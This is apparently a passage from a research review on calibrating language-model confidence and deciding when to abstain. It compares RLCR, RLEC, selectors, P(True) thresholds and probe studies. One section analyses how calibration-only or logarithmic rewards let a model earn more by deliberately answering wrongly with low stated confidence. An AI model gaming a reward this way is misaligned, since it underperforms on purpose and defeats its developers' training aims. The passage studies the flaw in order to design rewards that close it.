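| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy, and it did slightly better than the classifier, which needs a second large model. But its calibration error on other subjects was 21 points, which is enough to put many answers on the wrong side of a threshold.

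RLCR's Brier loss on HotpotQA was 0.21, down from 0.37 with right-or-wrong rewards. A model with the same accuracy that stated 62% confidence in every answer would have had a loss of about 0.235. Most of the improvement therefore came from lowering confidence overall rather than from distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

On mathematics, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 26 to 10 points, the same as the classifier's. But the classifier ranked answers better, giving a random right answer a higher score than a random wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 67% for RLCR. Fine-tuning the model on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR raised RLCR's figure to 78%, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 51% to 44%.

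The reward reduced calibration error more than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues prompted the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34 points. The RLCR model's error was 9 points even without the analysis. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), uses the confidence that the model outputs during its reasoning as well as at the end.

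### How much correctness has to count

A reward for calibration alone can teach a model to be wrong. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If it tries its best and states 30%, its expected Brier loss is 0.21. If it gives an answer that is certainly wrong and states 0%, its loss is zero. The reward therefore needs a term for correctness, with some weight w:

w·y − (p − y)².

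If the model states p = q, the expected reward is wq − q(1 − q), and its slope in q is w − 1 + 2q. With w = 0, the slope is negative for every q below one half, so the model earns more on hard questions by answering wrongly and reporting low confidence. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che and colleagues conclude that w must be greater than 1, whereas RLCR uses w = 1.

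Equal weights are just enough. The expected reward is then q², which rises with q from 0 to 1, and Damani and colleagues prove that giving the most accurate answer with its true probability maximizes it. The averaging identity shows why. At each threshold, the best decision has an expected score of q − t or 0, whichever is larger. That score never falls as q rises, so the average over thresholds doesn't either.

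A larger weight is easier to justify by its effect on training than by its effect on the optimum. The reward for a right answer exceeds the reward for a wrong one by w − 1 + 2p, where p is the stated confidence. At w = 1, this gap is only 0.1 when the model states 5%, and zero when it states 0%. Once a model has learned to report low confidence on very hard problems, the reward therefore does little to push it towards finding the answer. At w = 2, the gap is always at least 1.

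Equal weights did not consistently reduce accuracy in the published results. RLCR's accuracy was within a percentage point of ordinary training on both HotpotQA and mathematics. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RLCR, it solved 16% of the hard AIME problems, compared with 21% after right-or-wrong training. For the 30B model, the figures were 26% and 27%. Wu and colleagues' 4B model, trained on the same reward, solved more problems on three hard competition sets than its counterpart trained on the right-or-wrong reward. A weight above 1 looks like an easy but optional precaution for very hard questions.

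The choice of scoring rule can matter more than the weight. With the logarithmic loss and w = 1, an answer with q = 0.5 and an accurate confidence report has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, reported at 0% confidence, gets a reward of 0. The model would therefore get a higher expected reward by answering wrongly on purpose whenever q is below about 0.65. Raising w shrinks this range but never removes it, because the logarithmic loss has no upper limit. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem in their logarithmic version by clipping probabilities near 0 and 1.

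### Other ways to get the number

The reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from what the model has written so far. With right-or-wrong rewards, the critic's squared-error loss is a Brier loss, so its prediction at the last token is an estimate of q. This estimate requires no extra training, and the model doesn't have to state its confidence in words.

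Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches after training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competition mathematics. They tested on BeyondAIME, which has 100 very hard problems, and SimpleQA, which is far from the training data. They report the share of correct decisions at a threshold of 0.5, which determines the score at λ = 1. The table gives that score in points per hundred questions.

| Model | BeyondAIME: right if it always answers | Score at λ = 1 | SimpleQA: right if it always answers | Score at λ = 1 |
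|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.1% | −37 | 6.2% | −80 |
| Stated confidence | 39.5% | 18 | 5.8% | −40 |
| Critic | 38.7% | 18 | 3.1% | −73 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 68.0% | 40 | 43.8% | 17 |

On mathematics, both methods raised the score from well below zero to above zero. A model trained on right-or-wrong rewards and then asked for its confidence scored −25, so the improvement didn't come from better mathematics. The critic had a smaller calibration error than the stated confidence on BeyondAIME, but it transferred much worse to SimpleQA.

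Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a skill that transfers to new subjects, and the model's stated confidence did improve on SimpleQA. But the model scored −40 there, far below the zero it would have got by always abstaining. It was right on about 6% of the questions but stated a confidence above one half on at least 40%.

The critic gives an estimate at every token, so a system could in principle stop a failing attempt partway through. Wu and colleagues found that the estimate fell when the reasoning reached a contradiction, not at the earlier step that caused it. Stopping when the estimate falls may therefore save some computation, but the drop doesn't show where the mistake was made.

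They trained the model to attach a confidence to each step of its final solution, so that a system could flag doubtful steps and leave the rest. The training data included only whether the final answer was right. Using the lowest step confidence as the confidence in the whole solution gave better estimates for individual steps than multiplying the step confidences together. With the lowest-confidence method, a correct step on BeyondAIME had a higher confidence than an incorrect one 79% of the time, up from 62% before training.

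Che and colleagues used a small linear layer to read the confidence from the model's activations on the question, and set w to 2. They used the same mix of easy and hard questions on which the penalty for errors had made Qwen2.5-1.5B stop answering. With the linear layer, the share of easy questions above the threshold of 0.82 rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the 7B model reached 98% coverage and a Brier loss of 0.05. Moving the decision out of training therefore prevented the collapse, but the experiments don't show whether a confidence written in words would have improved as much.

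### Selecting answers from an unchanged model

The estimate can also come from a model that has not been trained to abstain. In the earlier comparison by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, a cut-off on the semantic entropy of the original models' answers gave fewer errors than *R-Tuning* at the same coverage.

Terven and colleagues started from P(True), the probability that Qwen3-14B assigns to "true" when asked whether its proposed answer is correct. They used 500 labelled TriviaQA questions to convert P(True) into an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. They also used 8,000 graded answers to train a selector, a copy of the model with a small set of extra parameters, to predict whether an answer is correct. They used both methods to select from the same answers at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

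Averaged over the two thresholds, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. The averages combine two quite different results:

| Threshold | P(True): coverage | Selective risk | Selector: coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 40.2% | 23.0% | about 41% | 16.2% |
| 0.85 | 0.1% | 0% | 20.9% | 11.3% |

At a threshold of 0.65, the selector answered about as often as the filter but made fewer errors. Almost all of its gain in coverage came at 0.85, where the calibrated P(True) exceeded the threshold on only two of 2,000 questions. Refitting the conversion on the selector's 8,000 labels didn't help, so the selector must have learned something about the answers that P(True) doesn't capture.

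On the scale 1 − t, 0, −t, the selector scored 4.2 points per hundred questions and the P(True) filter scored 2.4. The four versions of reinforcement learning that had shown no consistent gains scored between −2.7 and 0.9. The three selector runs took under two hours in total, compared with nearly 24 for the twelve reinforcement-learning runs. But the two approaches used different amounts of data, and a longer reinforcement-learning run might have done better.

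None of these methods beat always abstaining on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google. The selector came closest, at −1.2 points, but at the threshold of 0.85 a third of its answers were wrong. Strict grading explains part of this. In a sample of 150 responses from both sets, a human reviewer accepted 40 that the automatic check had marked as errors. With those corrections, the selector still scored slightly below zero on NQ-Open.

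Moon compared a threshold on P(True) applied outside the model with the models' own decisions when the prompt included the "I abstain" line. The table shows average scores over the 12 small models, in points per hundred questions on the same scale. The last column gives the score of a perfect selector, which shows every right answer and no wrong ones.

| t | Own decision: coverage | Score | Outside threshold: coverage | Score | Perfect selector |
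|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 2.5 | 46% | 9.2 | 23.7 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 0.8 | 17% | 1.2 | 11.9 |
| 0.9 | 8% | −0.5 | 4% | 0.1 | 4.7 |

The outside threshold performed clearly better at t = 0.5, mainly because the model answered far more questions with it. At 0.75 the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Both methods performed far worse than the perfect selector at every threshold.

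These results depended on calibrating with labeled questions of the same kind as the test questions. When Moon calibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and applied it to the more obscure PopQA, the system answered 29% of the questions at t = 0.75 and scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. It also scored about seven points below the models' own decisions. Calibrating on PopQA and applying the result to TriviaQA made the system too cautious, though it still beat the models' own decisions by about ten points at t = 0.5. The same P(True) can correspond to different accuracies on different subjects, and a conversion fitted on one dataset doesn't account for the difference.

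Moon also compared the outside threshold with fine-tuning the model to decide when to abstain. For OLMo 3, with 2,540 labelled questions for calibration, the outside threshold scored 7.9 points at t = 0.6 and 3.6 at t = 0.75, on the scale 1, 0, −λ. The better of the two fine-tuned versions scored 4.8 and −0.1 at the same thresholds. But with only 100 labels, the outside threshold lost points at t = 0.75.

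Moon used supervised fine-tuning, rather than a reward like RLCR's, to train OLMo 3 to state its confidence. This failed in two of three runs, where the model gave 29% for almost every answer. The same method worked on Qwen2.5-7B, where applying a threshold to the stated confidence scored 7.4 points at t = 0.75, slightly less than the 8.8 points from the model's fine-tuned decision to answer or abstain. Neither method did better on both models.

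### Trained decisions against RLCR

Mohamadi and colleagues compared their models, each trained with one fixed error penalty λ, with an RLCR-style model on MATH. They showed the RLCR-style model's answer only when its confidence exceeded λ/(1 + λ). The two approaches did equally well when errors had no penalty, but the fixed-penalty models scored higher at every other penalty, with the largest advantage at high penalties. They argue that a model shouldn't have to learn a full probability if it only has to make one decision.

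The averaging identity suggests why RLCR scores poorly at high penalties. Suppose q is 0.85 and the model states 0.95. RLCR's reward falls by only 0.01. At λ = 10 the threshold is about 0.91, so the system answers and has an expected score of 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65. Thresholds above 0.9 make up only a tenth of RLCR's average, so training does little to correct such an error. A developer who expects high penalties could give those thresholds more weight. The comparison also favours the fixed-penalty models in one respect, since a separate model was trained for each penalty, while a single RLCR model was used for all of them.

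RLEC is a fairer comparison because it also uses a single model for all thresholds. He et al. trained both methods on the same data. The table gives each method's average score over ten thresholds, in points per hundred questions, where a correct answer scores 1 − t, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t. It lists the two tests of obscure facts (AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA-Verified) separately from the other six sets.

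| Model and method | Six other sets | Two obscure-fact sets | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, right-or-wrong | 16.1 | −19.3 | 7.2 |
| 4B, RLCR | 24.8 | −4.9 | 17.3 |
| 4B, RLEC | 22.9 | −7.8 | 15.3 |
| 30B, right-or-wrong | 20.2 | −25.4 | 8.8 |
| 30B, RLCR | 27.5 | −24.2 | 14.6 |
| 30B, RLEC | 27.6 | −7.4 | 18.8 |

RLCR does better at 4B, scoring higher than RLEC on six of the eight sets. RLEC does better overall at 30B, but RLCR still scores higher on four sets (MATH-500, AIME, MMLU-Pro and GPQA). Nearly all of RLEC's advantage at 30B comes from the questions about obscure facts, on which both methods score lower than a model that always abstains. With only one training run per method, the reversal between the two sizes could be due to chance.

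He and colleagues report that RLEC complied better with the stated accuracy at 4B, with an average shortfall of 1.3 percentage points over all questions, compared with 9.0 for RLCR. The difference is probably an artefact of the measure, which counts accuracy as zero when a model answers nothing. Abstaining on everything satisfies any accuracy target, so it shouldn't count as a violation. Under this measure, a model that meets every threshold up to 0.8 and abstains on everything at 0.9 has a shortfall of 90 points at one threshold in ten, which averages to exactly 9.0. RLCR has a shortfall of 9.0 on four of the eight sets.

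RLEC allows finer control than RLCR. The RLCR model gave confidence values only in steps of 0.1, so moving the threshold from 0.81 to 0.89 changed nothing, whereas much smaller threshold changes affected RLEC on AIME. At equal coverage, the two 30B models made similar numbers of errors, but RLEC could also reach lower coverage when the threshold required it.

### Limiting errors without a calibrated probability

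Conformal abstention, which Terven and colleagues describe as a related approach, needs only a score that ranks answers. A developer chooses a cut-off on that score using labelled questions. For example, to keep wrong answers to at most 5% of all questions, the developer can take 999 labelled questions and pick the lowest cut-off at which the system answers no more than 49 of them wrongly. The limit then holds on average for new questions from the same source as the labelled ones, however poor the score is.

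The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer. If the system answers only 10% of the questions, half of those answers can be wrong without breaking the 5% limit. The guarantee also does not produce Chow's rule. As with a limit on selective risk, a system that makes few errors on easy questions can stay within the limit while answering hard questions that Chow's rule would skip. The guarantee no longer holds when the subject of the questions changes, and calibrated thresholds also failed under that change in tests by Moon and by Terven and colleagues.

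### Whether this teaches the model the rule

RLCR's objective has the right optimum for the system as a whole. If p equals q, the thresholding step outside the model applies Chow's rule exactly, at any threshold. The language model has learned only the estimate, and the developer has supplied the rule. Without the thresholding step, the model answers every question and gives a confidence estimate with each answer.

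Having the model compare its confidence with the threshold may not work, either. When Moon put the probability of being correct in the prompt, the 12 small models hardly responded to the threshold next to it. RLCR's reward doesn't train that comparison, so a model could state an accurate confidence of 60% and still answer when the prompt sets a threshold of 90%.

This hardly matters for many products, because the developer controls what the user sees. When nobody has stated a threshold, a visible probability can even be more useful than a trained decision, because users can apply their own threshold. Someone playing a pub quiz can use an answer marked 80%, while a nurse checking a dose can see the same number and look up the dose instead.

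## Whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones

To follow Chow's rule, a model needs an estimate of q that is calibrated and ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for random estimates and 1 for perfect ranking.

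Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right. Both state 99% confidence in five answers and 90% in the other five. At λ = 3 the threshold is 75%, so both would show all ten answers and each score 6 − 12 = −6. A developer then recalibrates both models by replacing each stated confidence with the share of answers at that confidence that were right.

| Model | Right at 99% | Right at 90% | AUROC | After recalibration | New score |
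|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.71 | 80% and 40% | 1 |
| B | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.50 | 60% and 60% | 0 |

Both models are now calibrated, but only A's confidence can be used to pick out answers worth showing. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that temperature scaling leaves the AUROC unchanged, because it keeps confidence values in the same order. Adjusting confidence separately for each subject can improve the ranking, but only because it adds information about the subject.

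How well a model must rank its answers depends on how often it is right. After training on mathematics, the model of Wu and colleagues ranked its SimpleQA answers better than before, with an AUROC of 0.70 instead of 0.56. But only 6% of those answers were right, so there were about 16 wrong answers for every right one. For an answer to have an even chance of being right, its confidence level must be 16 times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. If confidence follows bell curves of equal width in the two groups, an AUROC of 0.70 puts only about one right answer in 2,000 at or above that level, so even with perfect recalibration this model would abstain on almost everything. RLEC probably had the same problem with obscure facts.

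### Five kinds of confidence signal

Researchers estimate q from the probability of the answer's tokens, the agreement between sampled answers (which semantic entropy measures), the model's stated confidence, and P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022. They also use probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's activations.

Whether token probabilities or stated confidence better separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones depends on the model and the questions. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared the two on multiple-choice questions. In four models that answered without reasoning first, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, and stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68. In reasoning models, stated confidence ranked answers better in four of seven comparisons. A reasoning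 model has often reached its answer before writing it, so the probability of the final answer token contains little information about uncertainty earlier in the reasoning.

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) got much better results from stated confidence on 100 TriviaQA questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.96 and 0.94 in two models, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement with three extra samples. The models made only nine and eight errors, so these figures are imprecise. Asking for confidence in the same answers with an equivalent prompt changed 4% to 9% of decisions at a threshold of 0.8.

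Fine-tuning can make a model's stated confidence more accurate without improving its answers. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) sampled several answers to each training question, measured how often the answers agreed, and converted that agreement into a probability of being right. They then trained the model to state that probability. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and its calibration error fell from 75 to 4 percentage points. In effect, the model learned to report in a single reply what would otherwise take several samples to measure.

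### Errors that the model repeats every time

A model that has learned a misconception may give the same wrong answer in every sample. The samples then agree perfectly, just as they do for a fact it has learned well, so drawing more of them doesn't help.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. The paper tests how well different signals separate right answers from these errors and from errors that vary between samples. The table gives AUROC values for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, with probes trained on a different set of questions.

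| Signal | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probe | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Probe with a second model's activations | 0.93 | 0.80 |

When errors vary across samples, semantic entropy is the best of the signals that need no training, but it is close to chance on self-consistent errors. The probe still does better than chance on these, so they are partly detectable from the model's activations.

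A second model helps because models often have different misconceptions. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Comparing the models would still miss a misconception that is widespread in the training text of both.

Making models larger doesn't seem to solve the problem. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors. This trend may not extend to current frontier models, which are much stronger.

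Such errors limit the thresholds at which agreement is useful. Suppose 90% of a model's unanimous answers are right. A system that uses only agreement can never assign an answer more than a 90% chance of being right. It should answer the unanimous questions at t = 0.75, but at t = 0.95 it should abstain on every question, including thousands whose answers the model knows.

### What ten models learned from predicting their own accuracy

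Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated whether training could go beyond agreement. They trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without reasoning, so the researchers could define accuracy as the probability that a model gave to the correct option. They defined consistency as

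1 − H/log M,

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. If a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if it isn't.

Yax and colleagues trained a linear layer to predict a model's accuracy from its activations before it answered. They trained a small set of extra parameters inside the model at the same time, and tested the predictions on topics left out of training. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy, while the trained predictions had a correlation of 0.73. Some of the improvement may come from reading a number from the activations instead of asking the model for it in words.

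On medical topics left out of training, such as ophthalmology, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). The predictions were far too high on many questions where the model consistently chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, they correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The other models generally showed the same pattern.

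The difference seems to come from how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test consisted of multiplying by a one-digit number, and training had included multiplying by longer numbers. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the predictions followed consistency. The predictions of models trained on science or medicine followed consistency on every test set, including arithmetic. Across 38,581 test questions, predictions followed accuracy less and consistency more as the distance from the nearest training questions grew (correlation 0.49).

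The models first learned to follow consistency. Those trained on science and medicine later learned their accuracy on individual training questions, but this didn't carry over to new topics. The prediction still followed consistency when the researchers read it from the middle of the network instead of the end, but most of the extra accuracy on arithmetic disappeared. The consistency signal is therefore not just a copy of the final output probabilities.

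A model can reasonably rely on consistency when it has no other information about a new topic. Its best prediction is then the average accuracy of equally consistent answers, although this will be too high for self-consistent errors. But that average can differ between subjects, as the accuracy at a given P(True) did in Moon's tests, so a model trained on medicine may answer legal questions that it should skip.

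### General difficulty and a model's own limits

A model can predict many of its errors just by recognising questions that are hard for most models. Suppose two models are equally good at history overall, but one is weak on Portugal and the other on Peru. An estimate of general difficulty would be the same for both, whereas a model that could assess its own accuracy would be less confident about the country it is weak on.

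One way to test whether a model can learn which questions it gets wrong, or only which questions are generally hard, is to train it on labels of another model's right and wrong answers. If it can learn only general difficulty, those labels should work about as well as its own. Cheng and colleagues trained models on other models' labels, but the result is inconclusive because those labels also contained more "I don't know" examples.

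The reverse test is to have another model make the predictions. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama could answer questions from the MMLU exam. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. This comparison is weak evidence because Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have done just as well.

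In the same study, when the predictors could also see Llama's replies, Qwen judged whether they were correct more accurately than Llama did, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions itself. A single Qwen3-8B trained on the records of eight models was on average 2.2 percentage points more accurate than eight copies each trained on one model's record, so training on other models' errors was evidently more useful than specialising in one model.

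Tan and colleagues found similar results for self-consistent errors. A probe on the activations of Llama-3.2-3B as it processed answers by Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.813. A probe on Qwen's own activations did only slightly better, at 0.825, although the Llama model is smaller and did not generate the answers.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. The models they compared were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. The researchers trained probes on all the questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. In this test, a model's own activations predicted its success better than another model's did on factual questions, but not on mathematics.

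The advantage was small, at 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC on TriviaQA for four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Judging from the published figures, even the probes on a model's own activations reached only about 0.49 to 0.57 on these questions, where chance is 0.5. The test also favours self-prediction, because another model's activations partly reflect that model's own success, which here is always the opposite of the outcome the probe must predict. But the same bias applies to mathematics, where no advantage appeared, so it probably doesn't explain the whole effect. A difference between factual questions and mathematics makes sense, since models remember different facts, while the difficulty of a calculation depends largely on the problem.

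A model that relies only on how difficult a question generally is can still follow Chow's rule, but it will abstain on obscure facts it happens to know and answer common questions whose answers it happens not to know.

### Stated confidence and the decision to answer

A model's confidence may also reflect its inclination to stand by an answer. Kumaran asked eight models, four of them reasoning models, to answer questions and state their confidence, using a prompt that did not mention abstention. In a later prompt, each model saw its own answer and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know".

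Stated confidence predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 in AUROC on average. Calibrated token probabilities predicted both about equally well. The gap alone doesn't prove that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. If a model states an imperfect estimate of q and abstains whenever that estimate is below 50%, the estimate will predict abstention perfectly but correctness only imperfectly.

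To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (AUROC 0.49). Some of the variation in stated confidence is therefore related to whether a model answers but not to whether it is right. This conclusion assumes that token probabilities capture most of the information about correctness in the model's confidence.

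The pattern also appears in the activations of Gemma 4 31B. Just after the answer, before the model had seen the option to abstain, one probe predicted whether it would abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 for abstention and 0.53 for correctness.

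Kumaran then shifted the model's activations along the average difference in activations between answers with high and low stated confidence, after removing the part shared with token probabilities. Pushing Gemma 4 towards low confidence made it abstain more often. The opposite push had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with.

Kumaran and colleagues had earlier changed how often Gemma 3 27B abstained in a similar way. They chose their direction by comparing the model's confidence in its best option with its confidence in abstaining, so the direction may have represented a tendency to abstain rather than confidence. The Gemma 4 experiment is stronger evidence that confidence affects whether a model abstains, because its direction comes from activations recorded before abstention was an option.

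In Kumaran's main experiments, every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones on every question set, by 3 to 26 percentage points. A model's inclination to answer thus contains some information about whether its answer is right, but the model may still apply the wrong threshold. According to Moon, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions in an earlier study when told to do so below 10% confidence, although the questions had four options and a blind guess would be right 25% of the time.

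### The case for self-knowledge, and what would confirm it

The best argument that models have usable self-knowledge is that training them on one kind of judgement can improve another. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, Llama-3.1-8B learned when to answer a question and when to delegate it. Its only training labels were "answer" and "delegate", but its stated confidence also came to match its uncertainty better. There would be little reason for this improvement if the model had only learned to delegate certain topics. Changing activations along related directions altered the model's stated confidence but mostly preserved the accuracy of its answers.

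*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* tests whether models act on their own confidence instead of asking them to report it. It finds increasingly strong evidence of this ability in frontier models released since early 2024. Together with the high AUROC values on errors that vary, these results are good evidence that models have a usable internal signal of uncertainty and that training can increase how much it affects what they say and decide. But the Llama study compared stated confidence with the model's uncertainty between options, not with whether its answer was right, so a model that repeats a misconception with full confidence could score well.

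Transfer to new subjects would be stronger evidence, provided it showed more than better average calibration. Suppose one model is better at medicine than law, and another is the reverse. A developer trains each to predict its own success on history and science, then tests both on medicine and law without refitting anything. If the models have self-knowledge, each should be more confident in its stronger subject and should predict its own errors better than the other model can. Each should also give higher confidence to its unanimous right answers than to its unanimous wrong ones. At several thresholds, the answers each model gives should be accurate enough to score better than always abstaining.

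Published results meet only parts of this standard. Steyvers and colleagues found that fine-tuning on general knowledge and mathematics also improved confidence estimates in law and medicine, but by less than in the training subjects. Training a model to state its confidence as a number didn't reliably help it choose which of two questions it was more likely to get right, and training it to choose didn't reliably improve its stated confidence. If both judgements used the same estimate of q, improving one should have improved the other. Training on both tasks together gave broader gains.

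The ability of Wu and colleagues' model to rank right answers above wrong ones transferred from mathematics to SimpleQA, but its calibration error there was still 46 percentage points. Selectors and external thresholds have also done worse on unfamiliar question sets. By contrast, a general predictor that Xiao and colleagues trained on eight models ranked answers on a new set of questions better than a predictor trained on that set. It also matched that predictor's calibration after an adjustment using 5% of the questions. But the general predictor had learned from the records of many models, so its success is evidence that knowledge of which questions are generally hard transfers. It isn't evidence that a model's knowledge of its own abilities does.
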